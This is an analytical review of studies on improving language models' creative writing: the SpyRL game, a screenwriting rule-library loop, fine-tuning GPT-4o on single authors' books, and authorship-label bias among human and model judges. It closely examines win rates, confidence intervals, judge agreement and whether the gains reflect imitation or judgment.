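| Quality | GPT-4o, WritingPrompts | Readers, WritingPrompts | GPT-4o, WritingBench | Readers, WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 84.3% | 80.0% | 76.2% | 84.5% |
| Emotion | 76.8% | 82.5% | 75.7% | 85.0% |
| Coherence | 72.3% | 70.5% | 68.5% | 78.5% |
| Consistency | 70.1% | 64.5% | 68.0% | 73.5% |
| **Overall** | 81.3% | 80.0% | 75.1% | 85.0% |

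The readers' 80.0% preference rate over 200 prompts has a 95% interval of about 74% to 85%, so chance can't explain it. Gurung and Lapata had only 20 pairs for each comparison. The SpyRL model also beat R-Zero 78.5% of the time and Absolute Zero 74.0% of the time on WritingPrompts. Those wins add little evidence, because both methods were designed for problems with checkable answers and had barely changed the model's writing. GPT-4o preferred R-Zero's stories to the untrained model's 48.8% of the time and Absolute Zero's 54.0% of the time.

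Ten students each assessed 40 prompts, for a total of 400, so each prompt appears to have had only one rater. Motwani and colleagues calculated how often their three annotators agreed, but that isn't possible with one rater per prompt. The interval also treats 200 rankings as independent, although they come from only ten people. If two or three students happened to love the trained model's style, they could have moved the result by several points, but they couldn't have produced a lead this large.

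The WritingBench result deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. The model was trained on prompts for short stories, while WritingBench also includes prompts for marketing plans and legal documents. If the 200 prompts are a fair sample of the benchmark, readers strongly preferred the trained model on many kinds of writing it hadn't been trained on. This is the best evidence in the paper that the improvement goes beyond stories. A breakdown by field would make that evidence much stronger, since the literary prompts could account for a large part of the lead.

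What readers liked is less certain. During training, the instructions told civilians to include subtext, a turning point, a payoff and fresh imagery. The model may have learned to follow these instructions without being asked. Readers could sincerely prefer the results, and these habits might suit most stories, but adding a turning point to every story doesn't show much judgment. The scores fit this explanation, because readers' preferences were strongest for novelty and emotion and weakest for consistency. A simple control would be to give the untrained model the same writing instructions at test time and ask readers to compare its stories with the trained model's.

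The paper doesn't report how long the stories are or how much they differ from one another. Length could have influenced both the students and GPT-4o. Variety matters because the voters' instructions treat a story inconsistent with the others as suspicious, which gives civilians a reason to write the obvious story. A reader who sees one response from each model can't tell whether a model repeats the same twist in its other stories.

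### How far GPT-4o matched the readers

The appendix compares GPT-4o's choices with the readers'. Readers agreed 91.0% of the time when GPT-4o chose the SpyRL response as better overall (precision), and GPT-4o chose the SpyRL response in 93.8% of the cases where readers preferred it (recall).

These figures are less impressive than they seem because readers preferred SpyRL in roughly 80% of comparisons. A judge that always chose SpyRL would therefore have a precision of about 80% and a recall of 100%. The reported figures imply that GPT-4o recognised only around 60% of the cases in which the reader did not prefer SpyRL. Some of these disagreements are probably due to the readers, since only one person judged each case.

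The overall win rates still match closely, and the SpyRL model's win rate on WritingPrompts was 81.8% under Gemini 3.5 Flash, a judge from another model family. So the large gain on the trained task doesn't depend on GPT-4o's preferences. The agreement figures give much less reason to trust a judge in close contests, where it has to recognise losses about as often as wins.

### A near tie with ordinary grading

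Wang and colleagues also trained models the conventional way, with a larger model scoring each attempt against a written list of criteria. The SpyRL model beat the one trained with Qwen3.5-27B as the grader 59.3% of the time on WritingPrompts. Against the one trained with GPT-4o as the grader, it won 48.9% of the time on WritingPrompts and 48.2% on WritingBench, close to a tie. It was ahead on emotion (54.2% on WritingPrompts) and behind on consistency (44.5%).

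If GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, as it did the paper's other paired tests, the version trained on its grades had an advantage, and the near tie might understate how good the SpyRL stories are. But the result makes it harder to argue that hidden information teaches something special, because ordinary grading by a strong model did about as well. SpyRL's clearest advantage is cost, since it needed no outside grader and the GPT-4o grading cost about $900.

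### Testing each model on the other tasks

Wang and colleagues trained separate models on creative writing, summarising government reports and maths, then tested each on tasks it hadn't trained on. The table gives GPT-4o's preference for each model over untrained Qwen3-4B. The ranges cover the two writing benchmarks and the five summarisation benchmarks.

| Training | Creative writing | Summarisation |
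|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model against itself) | 51.0–51.2% | 50.9–52.4% |
| Creative writing | **75.1–81.3%** | 51.8–56.1% |
| Summarisation | 59.1% | **68.4–80.2%** |
| Mathematics | 40.9% | 41.7–45.6% |

The figures in bold are for the trained task. The model trained on summarisation gained about a quarter to a third as much on writing as the model trained on writing did, depending on the writing benchmark. The writing model gained only about a tenth as much on summarisation as the summarisation model did. It averaged 53.8% on the five summarisation benchmarks, while the untrained model averaged 51.7% against itself. On VCSum, a set of Chinese meeting transcripts, both scored 51.8%, so there was no measurable transfer.

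The model trained on summaries improved in different ways from the model trained on stories. Its stories won 64.2% of comparisons on coherence and 63.1% on consistency, but only 53.2% on emotion and 55.8% on novelty, which training on stories had helped most. The voters in the summarisation game checked whether a summary was complete, clearly structured and faithful to the main point, so a model trained this way could reasonably learn to write more orderly stories too.

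If the model had only picked up the style of government reports, its stories should have become worse. The 59.1% is modest but useful evidence that some skill in organising a text carries over between tasks. Longer or more complete stories could also explain the result, which is hard to rule out without length figures.

The weak transfer from writing to summaries is more ambiguous, because it could occur whether the model gained better judgment about fiction or only learned to add fresh imagery. Much of what makes a story good, such as knowing when to reveal a clue, doesn't help in summarising a meeting. The result does count against the hope, in the paper's conclusion, that this kind of training will improve open-ended abilities in general.

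Changing the subject matter hurt results much less than changing the task. A model trained to summarise biomedical articles won 68.9% of comparisons on biomedical articles and 69.5% on legislative bills, although the untrained model's score against itself was also a little higher on bills. The trained model's summaries of bills also became more similar to human ones, with ROUGE-L rising from 41.3 to 46.8, even though SpyRL never rewards a model for matching a human summary. So higher overlap with a reference isn't always a sign of copying. It can also come from choosing the same facts, or just from writing summaries of a similar length.

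GPT-4o was the only judge for the cross-task win rates. Wang and colleagues used human readers and Gemini only to compare models on the kind of task the models were trained on. If the cross-task test had 200 prompts, like each half of the human ranking, the 95% confidence interval around 59.1% would run from about 52% to 66%, and none of the writing model's results on summaries would be distinguishable from chance. A slight bias in GPT-4o towards longer or tidier text could also explain a preference this small. A few hundred human comparisons between the summarisation model's stories and the untrained model's would be more useful than another result on a trained task.

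The drop to 40.9% after maths training works as a negative control. If playing the game were enough to make GPT-4o prefer a model's prose, the maths-trained model should have gained too. Poor writing from maths-trained models isn't unusual. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), several scored an average of 10 to 25 points lower across chat and creative writing than models trained to think before answering chat prompts. That comparison doesn't show whether maths training made them worse.

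A different game with hidden information also did little for stories. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models on Codenames, where one player gives a one-word clue and another has to work out which words on a board it refers to. A program can check every guess, so the reward doesn't depend on a judgment of quality. After training, Qwen3-4B's creativity score for very short stories, given by a model judge, stayed at 2.67, while coherence fell from 4.44 to 4.26. Its score for longer stories rose only from 39.25 to 39.61 out of 100. When the model listed unrelated words, the share of distinct words across its lists fell from 15.8% to 10.6%. SpyRL has no diversity figures, so a similar narrowing there could go unnoticed.

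One-word clues may be too unlike stories, whereas summaries at least require a model to compose a whole text. The larger Qwen3-8B did slightly better on both story tests after the same training, and its word lists became more varied.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such uneven results. In its mathematical model, reinforcement learning makes the strategies that worked in training more likely on related tasks and other strategies less likely. Performance on a new task improves if the favoured strategies suit it and declines if it needs the others. For example, spelling out every step helps with a proof but could spoil a story that depends on subtext.

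The outcome also depends on which strategies the model tended to use before training. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems, both improved at maths, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. SpyRL's cross-task results all come from Qwen3-4B, so another model could show more transfer from summaries to stories, or none.

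## Rebuilding screenplays from outlines: separating surface style from structure

Readers clearly preferred SpyRL's stories, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure what had changed in the writing. In July 2026, Li and colleagues published a screenwriting experiment that measured such changes by counting specific features of single lines and whole episodes. Showing a model professional scripts mostly made its lines of dialogue longer. Having it compare its own attempts with the originals changed how its episodes began and ended. Five readers preferred the resulting scripts to the untrained agent's, but two of them had co-written the paper, and those two preferred the scripts much more strongly than the other three did.

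### The loop and its rule cards

The training corpus has 20 scripts for short dramas, which are series made for phone screens. The paper calls these scripts novels, and each has 49 to 70 episodes. Professional screenwriters wrote them all, and all became successful series on TikTok. Most are billionaire romances or revenge dramas.

In the corruption step, a model reduces each episode to an outline that keeps the story but removes the dialogue, physical action and pacing. A writing agent, a language model that can also look things up in files, then rebuilds the full script from the outline. Before writing, it picks relevant cards from a library of written rules, which starts empty. Another agent compares the attempt with the original and reports the differences, with no list of what to look for. An editing agent then revises the library. It can strengthen a card that helped, narrow one that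 misled the writer, merge duplicates, or add a card for a recurring mistake.

Three passes through the corpus took 174 rounds of edits. There is no numerical reward, and no model's weights (the numbers that ordinary training adjusts) change. Everything the agent has learned is in the library, which anyone can read.

This made memorisation much easier to spot than it would be inside a model's weights. In early versions, one card grew to 2,500 lines and became a log of incidents from particular training novels. Li and colleagues then limited the rules on each card to 1,200 tokens, which forced the editing agent to generalise.

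The final library has 23 cards. One of them tells the agent how to choose props, and its rules include these:

- An angry character should grab something cheap and use it at once, for example by smashing a phone.
- A prop meant to humiliate someone should make sense in a single frame, like a cross drawn on a mirror in red lipstick.
- A dropped prop should cause something. A character might drop a flashlight and end up in someone's arms.

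The card's introduction warns that the model tends to use stereotyped, expensive props where human writers use everyday ones. Nobody could learn this from the human scripts alone, because it describes the model's own writing.

Some of the advice suits only short drama. Another card calls the form "an emotion-delivery machine, not a work of storytelling art" and warns against complex subtext and careful foreshadowing, so by its standard Maud's stopped watch would be a mistake.

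### Ten things to count

For the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all 385 episodes of six held-out novels in four configurations, each with the same limit on how much text it could read:

- **Empty library:** the agent has the outline and no rules.
- **Examples:** the prompt also includes 24 episodes by human writers.
- **Distilled rules:** the agent has a library that a model drew directly from the 20 training novels, without making any attempts to compare with them.
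- **Loop:** the agent has the library from the reconstruction loop.

The examples and the distilled rules are controls for imitation, much like SFT in the other experiments.

Li and colleagues decided against having a model score each script from 1 to 5, because the same script could get a 2 on one run and a 4 on the next. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also reports that at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common score for the same answer.

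Instead, they worked with short-drama professionals to define ten metrics, each based on whether a specific thing happens in the script. For example, a judge only has to find and quote the last few lines of an episode to decide whether it stops before the outcome is clear, whereas rating the ending from 1 to 5 would require deciding what makes an ending good.

A simple program counted five features of individual lines. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the other five, which concern the structure of an episode. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with 94% of Gemini's verdicts. Two judges answering yes or no at random, at the rates in the table below, would agree 50% to 60% of the time, so the verdicts are fairly stable.

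The model judges could still be wrong. In essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that each model judge scored consistently but with its own bias. Agreement between two model families makes such a bias less likely here, though three families all accepted Zhou's wrong maths answers. People could check a sample of endings fairly quickly.

| Metric, per episode unless noted | Preferred direction | Empty library | Examples | Distilled rules | Loop | Human |
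|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per dialogue line | none | 5.6 | 10.2 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| Longest run of dialogue, in turns | none | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Voice-overs | none | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.56 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Lines describing thoughts a camera can't show | fewer | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Dramatic "stimulus" words | more | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| Conflicts per 1,000 words | more | 2.10 | 2.00 | 1.81 | 3.69 | 3.47 |
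| Hard-cut ending (stops mid-action) | more | 34% | 34% | 32% | 67% | 62% |
| Cold open (starts in conflict) | more | 52% | 52% | 52% | 74% | 59% |
| Characters use key props, not just look at them | more | 46% | 45% | 48% | 58% | 57% |
| Ending twist | none | 33% | 34% | 32% | 31% | 31% |

### Longer lines, but the same endings

Human examples raised the average length of a line of dialogue from 5.6 words to 10.2, almost three quarters of the way to the human average of 11.9. None of the four yes-or-no checks of structure changed by more than about a point. So the agent can pick up part of the surface style of a professional script without getting better at structure.

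Even in surface style, the agent moved much closer to the human figure on only one of the five line-level metrics, dialogue length. It used slightly fewer stimulus words than before and wrote slightly more lines that no camera could film, and both changes took it further from the professionals.

Even with a library of 131 cards, the distilled rules did no better on structure. They also made the agent use seven times as many voice-overs.

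The loop had nearly the opposite effect. Hard-cut endings rose from 34% to 67% and cold opens from 52% to 74%, while dialogue lines reached only 7.3 words. The examples made the screenplays sound more like the originals without producing these structural gains, which is good evidence against the simplest imitation explanation, that sounding like the originals is enough to improve structure.

It doesn't rule out imitation of structural habits. Ending mid-action is a convention of short drama, and a model can follow that convention even where it doesn't help. The metrics also overlap heavily with the rules. A library the loop built from only five novels already included an instruction to end on the bombshell line and cut to black before anyone reacts, which is close to the definition of a hard-cut ending. So the hard-cut metric partly measures whether the agent follows its instructions.

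Finding those instructions still counts in the loop's favor, since nobody told the comparing agent what to look for. An experimenter could test how much more the loop adds by putting the metrics' definitions in the prompt of an agent with an empty library. If that agent also reached 67%, the loop's contribution to endings would be limited to finding a rule that a professional could have written quickly.

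Li and colleagues argue that examples and distilled rules fail because professional scripts contain no amateur mistakes, so they can't show the agent what it does wrong. The prop card fits that explanation. But the distilled library is about four times as long as the loop's, so the agent may have had trouble finding the right card. Cutting both libraries to the same length would help separate these explanations.

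A small test in another company's production software shows that much depends on the agent reading the right card. The team used the software, which produces storyboards rather than scripts, to generate five episodes of one new title with and without the library. In the first episode, a wife takes off her wedding ring while her husband, who doesn't notice, sneers that she'll come crawling back. In their reasoning, both versions of the agent identified his failure to notice as the hook. The version with the library stopped as the ring touched the table, while the other continued for five more shots, including his reaction.

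By the fifth episode, the agent with the library was opening fewer cards and did not open the one on endings. It had not learned anything about endings that it could use without opening that card. The episode faded out on a note on a nightstand, and 17 of its 21 lines were voice-over, compared with 10 voice-over lines in the version without the library.

The size of the improvement is also less certain than its direction. After successive passes through the 20 novels, the hard-cut rate was 63%, 55% and 67%. Libraries trained on five and ten novels reached 56% and 45%. All five rates are well above 34%, but the headline figure, 67%, is the highest of them. The paper's confidence intervals account for variation among episodes but not between training runs.

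### Closer to the original, or further in the preferred direction

Six of the ten metrics have a preferred direction. For the counts, Li and colleagues also report the distance from the human script of the same episode:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert x_i - h_i\rvert$$

Here $x_i$ is the count in the agent's version of episode $i$, $h_i$ is the count in the original, and $n$ is the number of episodes.

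A method can match the human average without getting any closer to the originals. Suppose the human version of one episode has one conflict and the human version of another has five. An agent that writes one conflict in each episode has an average of 1 and an average distance of 2 from the originals. An agent that writes three in each matches the human average of 3, but its average distance is still 2 because it is off by two in each episode.

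The real figures look much like this. The loop raised the number of conflicts per thousand words from 2.10 to 3.69, close to the human 3.47, yet the distance fell only from 2.17 to 2.06. The agent seems to have learned roughly how much conflict a short drama contains, but not much about which episodes the professionals gave more or less conflict. The evidence is weak, however, because another good writer might also put the conflicts in different places, and higher counts allow larger misses.

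For the yes-or-no checks, the paper gives only the gap between the overall rates. If the agent picked 67% of episodes at random to end on a hard cut, it would match the original writer's choice about 54% of the time. Comparing its actual agreement rate with that figure would be a simple test of whether the agent responds to the story or just applies the rule often.

Scoring by a preferred direction avoids penalising a good script for differing from the original, but it sets no upper limit, so an agent that ended every episode on a hard cut would get a perfect score. With an empty library, Claude Opus 4.8 already used cold opens in 68% of episodes, compared with 59% for the professionals. Two libraries raised this to 74% and 79%, which counts as an improvement even though both moved the agent further from the professionals.

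Exceeding the human rate could still be an improvement. Professional writers have deadlines and off days, and an agent that opens more episodes with a fight might hold more viewers. In the July version of the paper, Li and colleagues treat a higher rate as a gain, arguing that professionals often break a rule for a larger effect. But if professionals do so on purpose, knowing when is part of the skill, and an agent that breaks the rule less often may be missing the occasions that call for it.

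With Sonnet, the agent's rate of cold opens exceeds the human rate by 15 percentage points, so there must be nearly 60 episodes in which the agent opens cold and the original doesn't. Asking readers which opening they prefer in those episodes could help show whether the agent is using cold opens skillfully or applying a rule too often.

Voice-over is a clearer case of a rule doing harm. The library trained on ten novels limited the agent to two voice-overs per episode and listed situations that suit one. The agent had averaged only 0.35 per episode without a library, so these instructions mainly encouraged it to use more. Its average rose to 1.09, compared with 0.22 for the human writers.

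In the July version, redundant voice-overs also appeared in 1% of episodes without the library, 5% with it, and none of the human scripts. The figures in the table come from the September revision, which replaced that metric and some others.

### What five readers preferred

The revision added a reader study with 45 pairs of scripts, 15 for each of three comparisons. Five readers judged every pair without knowing which version was which. Three were outside professionals: a screenwriter, a producer of AI short dramas and a TikTok editor. The others were two of the paper's authors, who took part as general readers.

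The table splits the votes between the two groups. Net preference is the average vote, where a vote for the second version is +1, a tie is 0 and a vote for the first is −1.

| First version vs second version | Outside readers: first–tie–second | Authors: first–tie–second | All: first–tie–second | Net preference for the second, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty library vs loop | 14–7–24 | 3–2–25 | 17–9–49 | 43% (23% to 61%) |
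| Empty library vs human | 6–7–32 | 3–2–25 | 9–9–57 | 64% (43% to 81%) |
| Loop vs human | 16–6–23 | 5–1–24 | 21–7–47 | 35% (15% to 53%) |

Readers chose the loop's scripts over the empty library's in 49 of 75 judgments. The authors did so in 25 of 30. The outside readers chose the loop's scripts in 24 of 45 and the empty library's in 14. Even if all the outside votes were independent, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in seven. The producer preferred the empty library's scripts, 7 to 5.

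The intervals don't account for this, because they come from resampling the 15 episodes while keeping the same five readers. They show that other episodes would probably give a similar result with these readers, but a new group of readers might respond differently. Agreement among these readers was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.197), about the same as among Gurung and Lapata's readers.

The authors' knowledge of the rules is a likelier problem than simple favouritism towards their own system. Someone who has spent months working on hard-cut endings will probably recognise one without a label, and may value it more than an ordinary viewer would. Simple favouritism seems less likely because the authors also preferred the human originals to the loop's scripts, by 24 to 5, while the outside readers were much more divided.

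The screenwriter tended to prefer the loop's scripts to the human originals, while the other two outside readers preferred the originals. She chose the loop's script in 9 of 15 pairs and the original in four, with two ties. She said that some of the originals failed to hold the hook at the end or had too little going on, and that the loop's versions had more tension and more striking characters. Her reasons suggest that the metrics capture something at least one professional cares about. But professionals helped design the metrics, so another professional could be expected to share their taste. A split at least this uneven would also occur by chance about one time in four.

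When readers chose a human script over one from the loop, they most often gave the dialogue as the reason. The loop's dialogue sounded too literary, or like someone reading aloud. So the remaining weakness was partly surface style, which the examples had at least begun to change. Giving the agent both the library and the examples would be worth trying.

The study never showed readers scripts from the agent with human examples or distilled rules, so it left out the comparison that matters most for the imitation question. The metrics show that the loop changed structure more than these controls did, but they don't measure whether readers would notice or care. Having outside readers judge fifteen pairs of scripts, one from the loop and one from the agent with human examples, would have been more informative than comparing the empty library with the human originals.

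### Stories without an outline

Every episode in the test began with an outline of the human version, so the agent never had to decide what happens. The outline had probably already determined the ending twists, which may be why they stayed between 31% and 34% whatever the agent had to read.

Many of the choices that distinguish human stories from AI ones are made before the script is written. *StoryScope* (2026) found that human writers use more time jumps and flashbacks and connect more subplots to a larger theme, while AI stories tend to follow one line of events with few loose ends. The ten metrics measure pacing and staging, which are only part of what a writer would call structure, and don't cover any of these choices.

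Neither version of the paper tests the library on another genre of writing or without a supplied outline. The storyboard test changes the format but still uses a short drama with an outline.

Suitable tests without an outline already exist. *One Sentence, One Drama* (2026) has a benchmark of 50 one-sentence story prompts in seven categories of short drama. *DraMaze* (October 2026) starts with open-ended ideas adapted from old books and asks for series of 20, 40 or 60 episodes. An agent could attempt either test with the loop's library, and again with an empty library as the control. A fair comparison would also need to ignore anything determined by the prompt. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) examines this problem by checking which of StoryScope's 304 story features relate to each prompt.

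The closest thing to a test in another field comes from software. In *Learning to Commit*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt 24 past changes to a program, compare its work with what the human programmers did, and write rules from the differences. On seven later changes, the files it edited overlapped 80% with those the programmers edited, compared with 61% without the rules. That was the largest gain among four ways of running the training, one of which produced no gain. Without rules, the agent's scores on the same seven tasks ranged from 61% to 72%, so part of the improvement could easily be chance. The researchers also wanted closer imitation, because their aim was for the agent's changes to fit in with an existing project.

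A country-house mystery would be a demanding test of the screenwriting library because a good solution depends on foreshadowing, which one of the cards advises against. The card's introduction limits it to short drama, so an agent with good judgment would ignore it here. The library's advice on endings and props might still help. If mystery readers preferred the scripts written with the library, and the clues still led to the killer, the result would be hard to explain as a habit copied from billionaire romances.

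## Models tuned on one author's books: what expert readers' preferences can show

Readers mostly preferred the scripts from Li and colleagues' loop to the untrained agent's, but that preference alone can't show whether an agent has learned to judge or to imitate. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) trained GPT-4o to imitate single authors by fine-tuning it on their complete works. Expert readers had clearly disliked ordinary chatbots' attempts at literary styles, but they slightly preferred the tuned models' excerpts to ones by trained human writers. So imitation can be enough to win a blinded comparison, at least over a page or so.

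### A page in someone else's voice

The human competitors were 28 writers, almost all students or graduates of American master's programs in creative writing (MFAs). For $75 each, they wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, with three writers per author. Their instructions included 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate. One summary, of a passage by Annie Ernaux, describes a family quarrel over lunch, the father dragging the mother through their café, her scream from the cellar, and all three back in the kitchen afterwards.

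In the prompted condition, three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote from the same instructions. For the fine-tuned condition, Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the books of 30 living authors from the list and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage, then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's words. They kept the passage used in the test out of the training data.

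This is plain SFT, but the task is very like reconstruction training.

The 28 writers also served as the expert readers, though they never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people from Prolific. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair of excerpts, one written by a human and one by AI. Readers saw only the pair when judging writing quality, but also saw the author's original passage when judging stylistic fidelity.

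### From losing to winning

| AI excerpts and question | Experts: odds ratio | Experts choosing AI | General readers: odds ratio | General readers choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |

An odds ratio above 1 favours AI, but these ratios look more dramatic than the preferences behind them. Each one divides the odds that an AI excerpt wins by the odds that a human excerpt wins. Since one wins exactly when the other loses, a share $p$ of choices for AI gives

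$$\mathrm{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the 8.16 as an eightfold preference, but the experts chose the tuned excerpt slightly less than three times as often as the human one. (For the prompted models the formula is only approximate, because those ratios average three models.)

The experts' 58% on quality has a 95% interval of 52% to 64%, which accounts for differences among readers but not among excerpts. Each tuned model wrote only one excerpt, so the result depends on 30 AI texts, and another 30 could have scored noticeably higher or lower.

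The fairest way to measure what tuning added is to compare GPT-4o with and without it. With prompting alone, the experts chose GPT-4o's excerpts 19% of the time for quality and 32% for style. With tuning, these figures rose to 58% and 74%, though they cover only 30 of the 50 authors. Claude did better than GPT-4o with prompting alone, winning 43% of the experts' comparisons on quality, with an interval of 33% to 54%.

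Chakrabarty and colleagues regenerated any excerpt from the tuned models that copied the original passage or left out part of the summary. They then had ordinary GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies. The readers therefore judged edited model output, so a fairer test would give the human excerpts the same edit.

The human excerpts were also pastiche. Nobody compared the AI excerpts with the authors' own passages for quality, or with stories the MFA writers had written in their own voices.

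### What a win is worth

A win supports the judgment explanation only so far as judgment makes the win more likely than imitation does. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{judgment} \mid \text{win})}{P(\text{imitation} \mid \text{win})} = \frac{P(\text{win} \mid \text{judgment})}{P(\text{win} \mid \text{imitation})} \times \frac{P(\text{judgment})}{P(\text{imitation})}$$

Suppose better judgment and mere imitation start out as equally likely explanations, and a model with better judgment would beat its untrained version 90% of the time. If a model that had only learned to imitate would win 75% of the time, a win raises the probability of better judgment from 50% to only 55%. Against an opponent that had learned the same texts by SFT, imitation alone should win only about half the time. If a model with better judgment would still win 90% of the time, a win would then raise the probability to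 64%. These numbers are illustrative, but the fine-tuning result is a good reason to think that imitation alone has a high chance of beating the untrained version.

This matters most for the next-chapter planner and the screenwriting loop, which both learned from professional fiction, and less for SpyRL, which didn't.

### Whether learning a style includes learning choices

An author's style includes what the author notices, leaves out and refuses to explain, as well as vocabulary. A model that learned to write like Han Kang might also have learned some of her choices, which would make it much harder to distinguish imitation from judgment.

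Some of the experts' written reasons support this. In one comparison of style, an expert preferred the passage from the model tuned on Junot Díaz because its ending left the narrator's questions unasked, as Díaz's does, while the human version spelled them out. Knowing when to stop explaining is a writing skill. But another expert pointed to the Spanish slang in the same pair, which a model could pick up from word frequencies.

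The experiment left little room for larger choices about the story. The summary had already fixed the events, such as whether Maud finds a stopped watch or a confession, and 450 words is too short to plant a clue and later explain it. A tuned model could still choose a telling detail or a good last line.

Resemblance to the author doesn't fully explain the preferences on quality, either. The model tuned on Kazuo Ishiguro's books won 94% of comparisons on style but only 49% on quality, while the one tuned on Tony Tulathimutte's won 18% on style and 56% on quality. Across the 30 authors, the correlation between the two win rates is about 0.43, so readers tended to rate closer imitations as better writing, with many exceptions. General readers supplied seven eighths of these judgments. For the experts alone, Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the correlation between style and quality judgments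 fell from 0.64 with prompting to 0.39 with tuning.

Training on more of an author's work made no measurable difference to win rates. The training sets ranged from 0.9 million to 10.9 million tokens, and their size explained less than 2% of the variation. A few books might be enough for a model to pick up an author's voice, but more books should probably help it learn how the author makes decisions. The result is only weak evidence that the models learned voice rather than decision-making, because some authors are harder to imitate than others, and the models for four of the authors with the most text got one pass of training instead of three.

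### Getting rid of the chatbot voice

Tuning may have worked partly by removing bad writing habits. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the tuned ones. The experts often complained about overwrought metaphors and overexplained endings in the prompted excerpts. In one quality comparison, two of the three experts objected to the same simile about an overcooked noodle.

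Chakrabarty and colleagues found that, in the prompted condition, the estimated chance that experts would prefer a text for its quality fell from 69% at an AI-detection score of 0.1 to 31% at a score of 0.9. This drop mostly reflects the experts' preference for the human excerpts, since nearly all of those scored close to 0 and nearly all the prompted ones scored close to 1. It is therefore weak evidence that experts penalized text for sounding like AI. After tuning, hardly any AI excerpts scored high, so the estimate of 68% at a score of 0.9 is very uncertain (37% to 89%). The analysis can't show whether experts would still mind detectable prose from a tuned model.

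Cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between detection and the experts' choices for prompted models, and almost none of it for tuned models. Cutting clichés improves writing, but a model can do that without learning anything from a particular author.

A simple control could show whether a model tuned on Sally Rooney's books writes better because of Rooney's choices or because of exposure to good prose in general. Researchers could give the same summary of a Rooney passage to that model and to one tuned on Han Kang's books, then ask experts only which excerpt is better written. If the two did equally well, the improvement would have come from exposure to good prose in general.

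### Experts and general readers

General readers preferred the prompted excerpts on quality in 57% of comparisons, and experts did in 27%. With general readers alone, the experiment would have shown a modest win for AI instead of the clear loss found with expert writers. General readers also agreed with one another much less, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.08 to 0.26, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 for the experts.

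In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the reasons general readers and experts gave for their preferences. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, and how imagery and syntax served the meaning. Part of this difference may come from the question, which asked readers to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, so general readers who mentioned flow were following the instructions.

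The experts' criteria are closer to what a writer would call judgment, but their agreement could also come from shared taste. All 28 lived in the United States, and most came from the same few programs. Editors of crime novels might disagree with them.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* appears to draw on the same experiment, with 131 general readers, so it isn't an independent replication. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 as independent support. In that quiz, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones. The quiz result fits the result for general readers, but it can't confirm the more surprising reversal among experts.

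Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them they had preferred AI excerpts. Many lost confidence in their ability to recognise good writing, and some began to question their criteria. This is a good reason to collect preferences before revealing who wrote each excerpt.

### How much a label changes the verdict

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, measured the effect of authorship labels directly. They took 30 pieces from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one dull anecdote in 99 ways, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then they asked 556 people which version better matched the named style, such as science fiction or Cockney. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw the labels swapped. Thirteen language models did the same task. In a second experiment, 14 models wrote their own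 versions, and the same 14 models judged these against Queneau's.

| Judges | AI chosen, no labels | AI chosen, correct labels | AI chosen, swapped labels | Shift from correct to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, second experiment | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

Among human readers, correct labels lowered the AI versions' share by 7.5 points compared with no labels. If the MFA readers had reacted the same way, their 58% preference for the tuned excerpts would have become a tie. The comparison is only rough, because the labels were tested on different readers, who judged how well a text fit a style instead of how good it was.

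The labels also named Queneau, so some of the effect on people could come from respect for a famous author. Haverals and Martin reran the test on the models with plain "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" labels and found a similar bias, but they didn't rerun that version with people.

People seemed to resist the labels when they could check the answer. One exercise bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. People chose this faulty version 39% of the time when the labels were correct and 18% when it was labeled as human. For the models, the same change in labels raised the rate from 29% to 64%. The human figures are imprecise because each group had just over 30 people, but they suggest that readers are harder to sway on questions with a definite answer.

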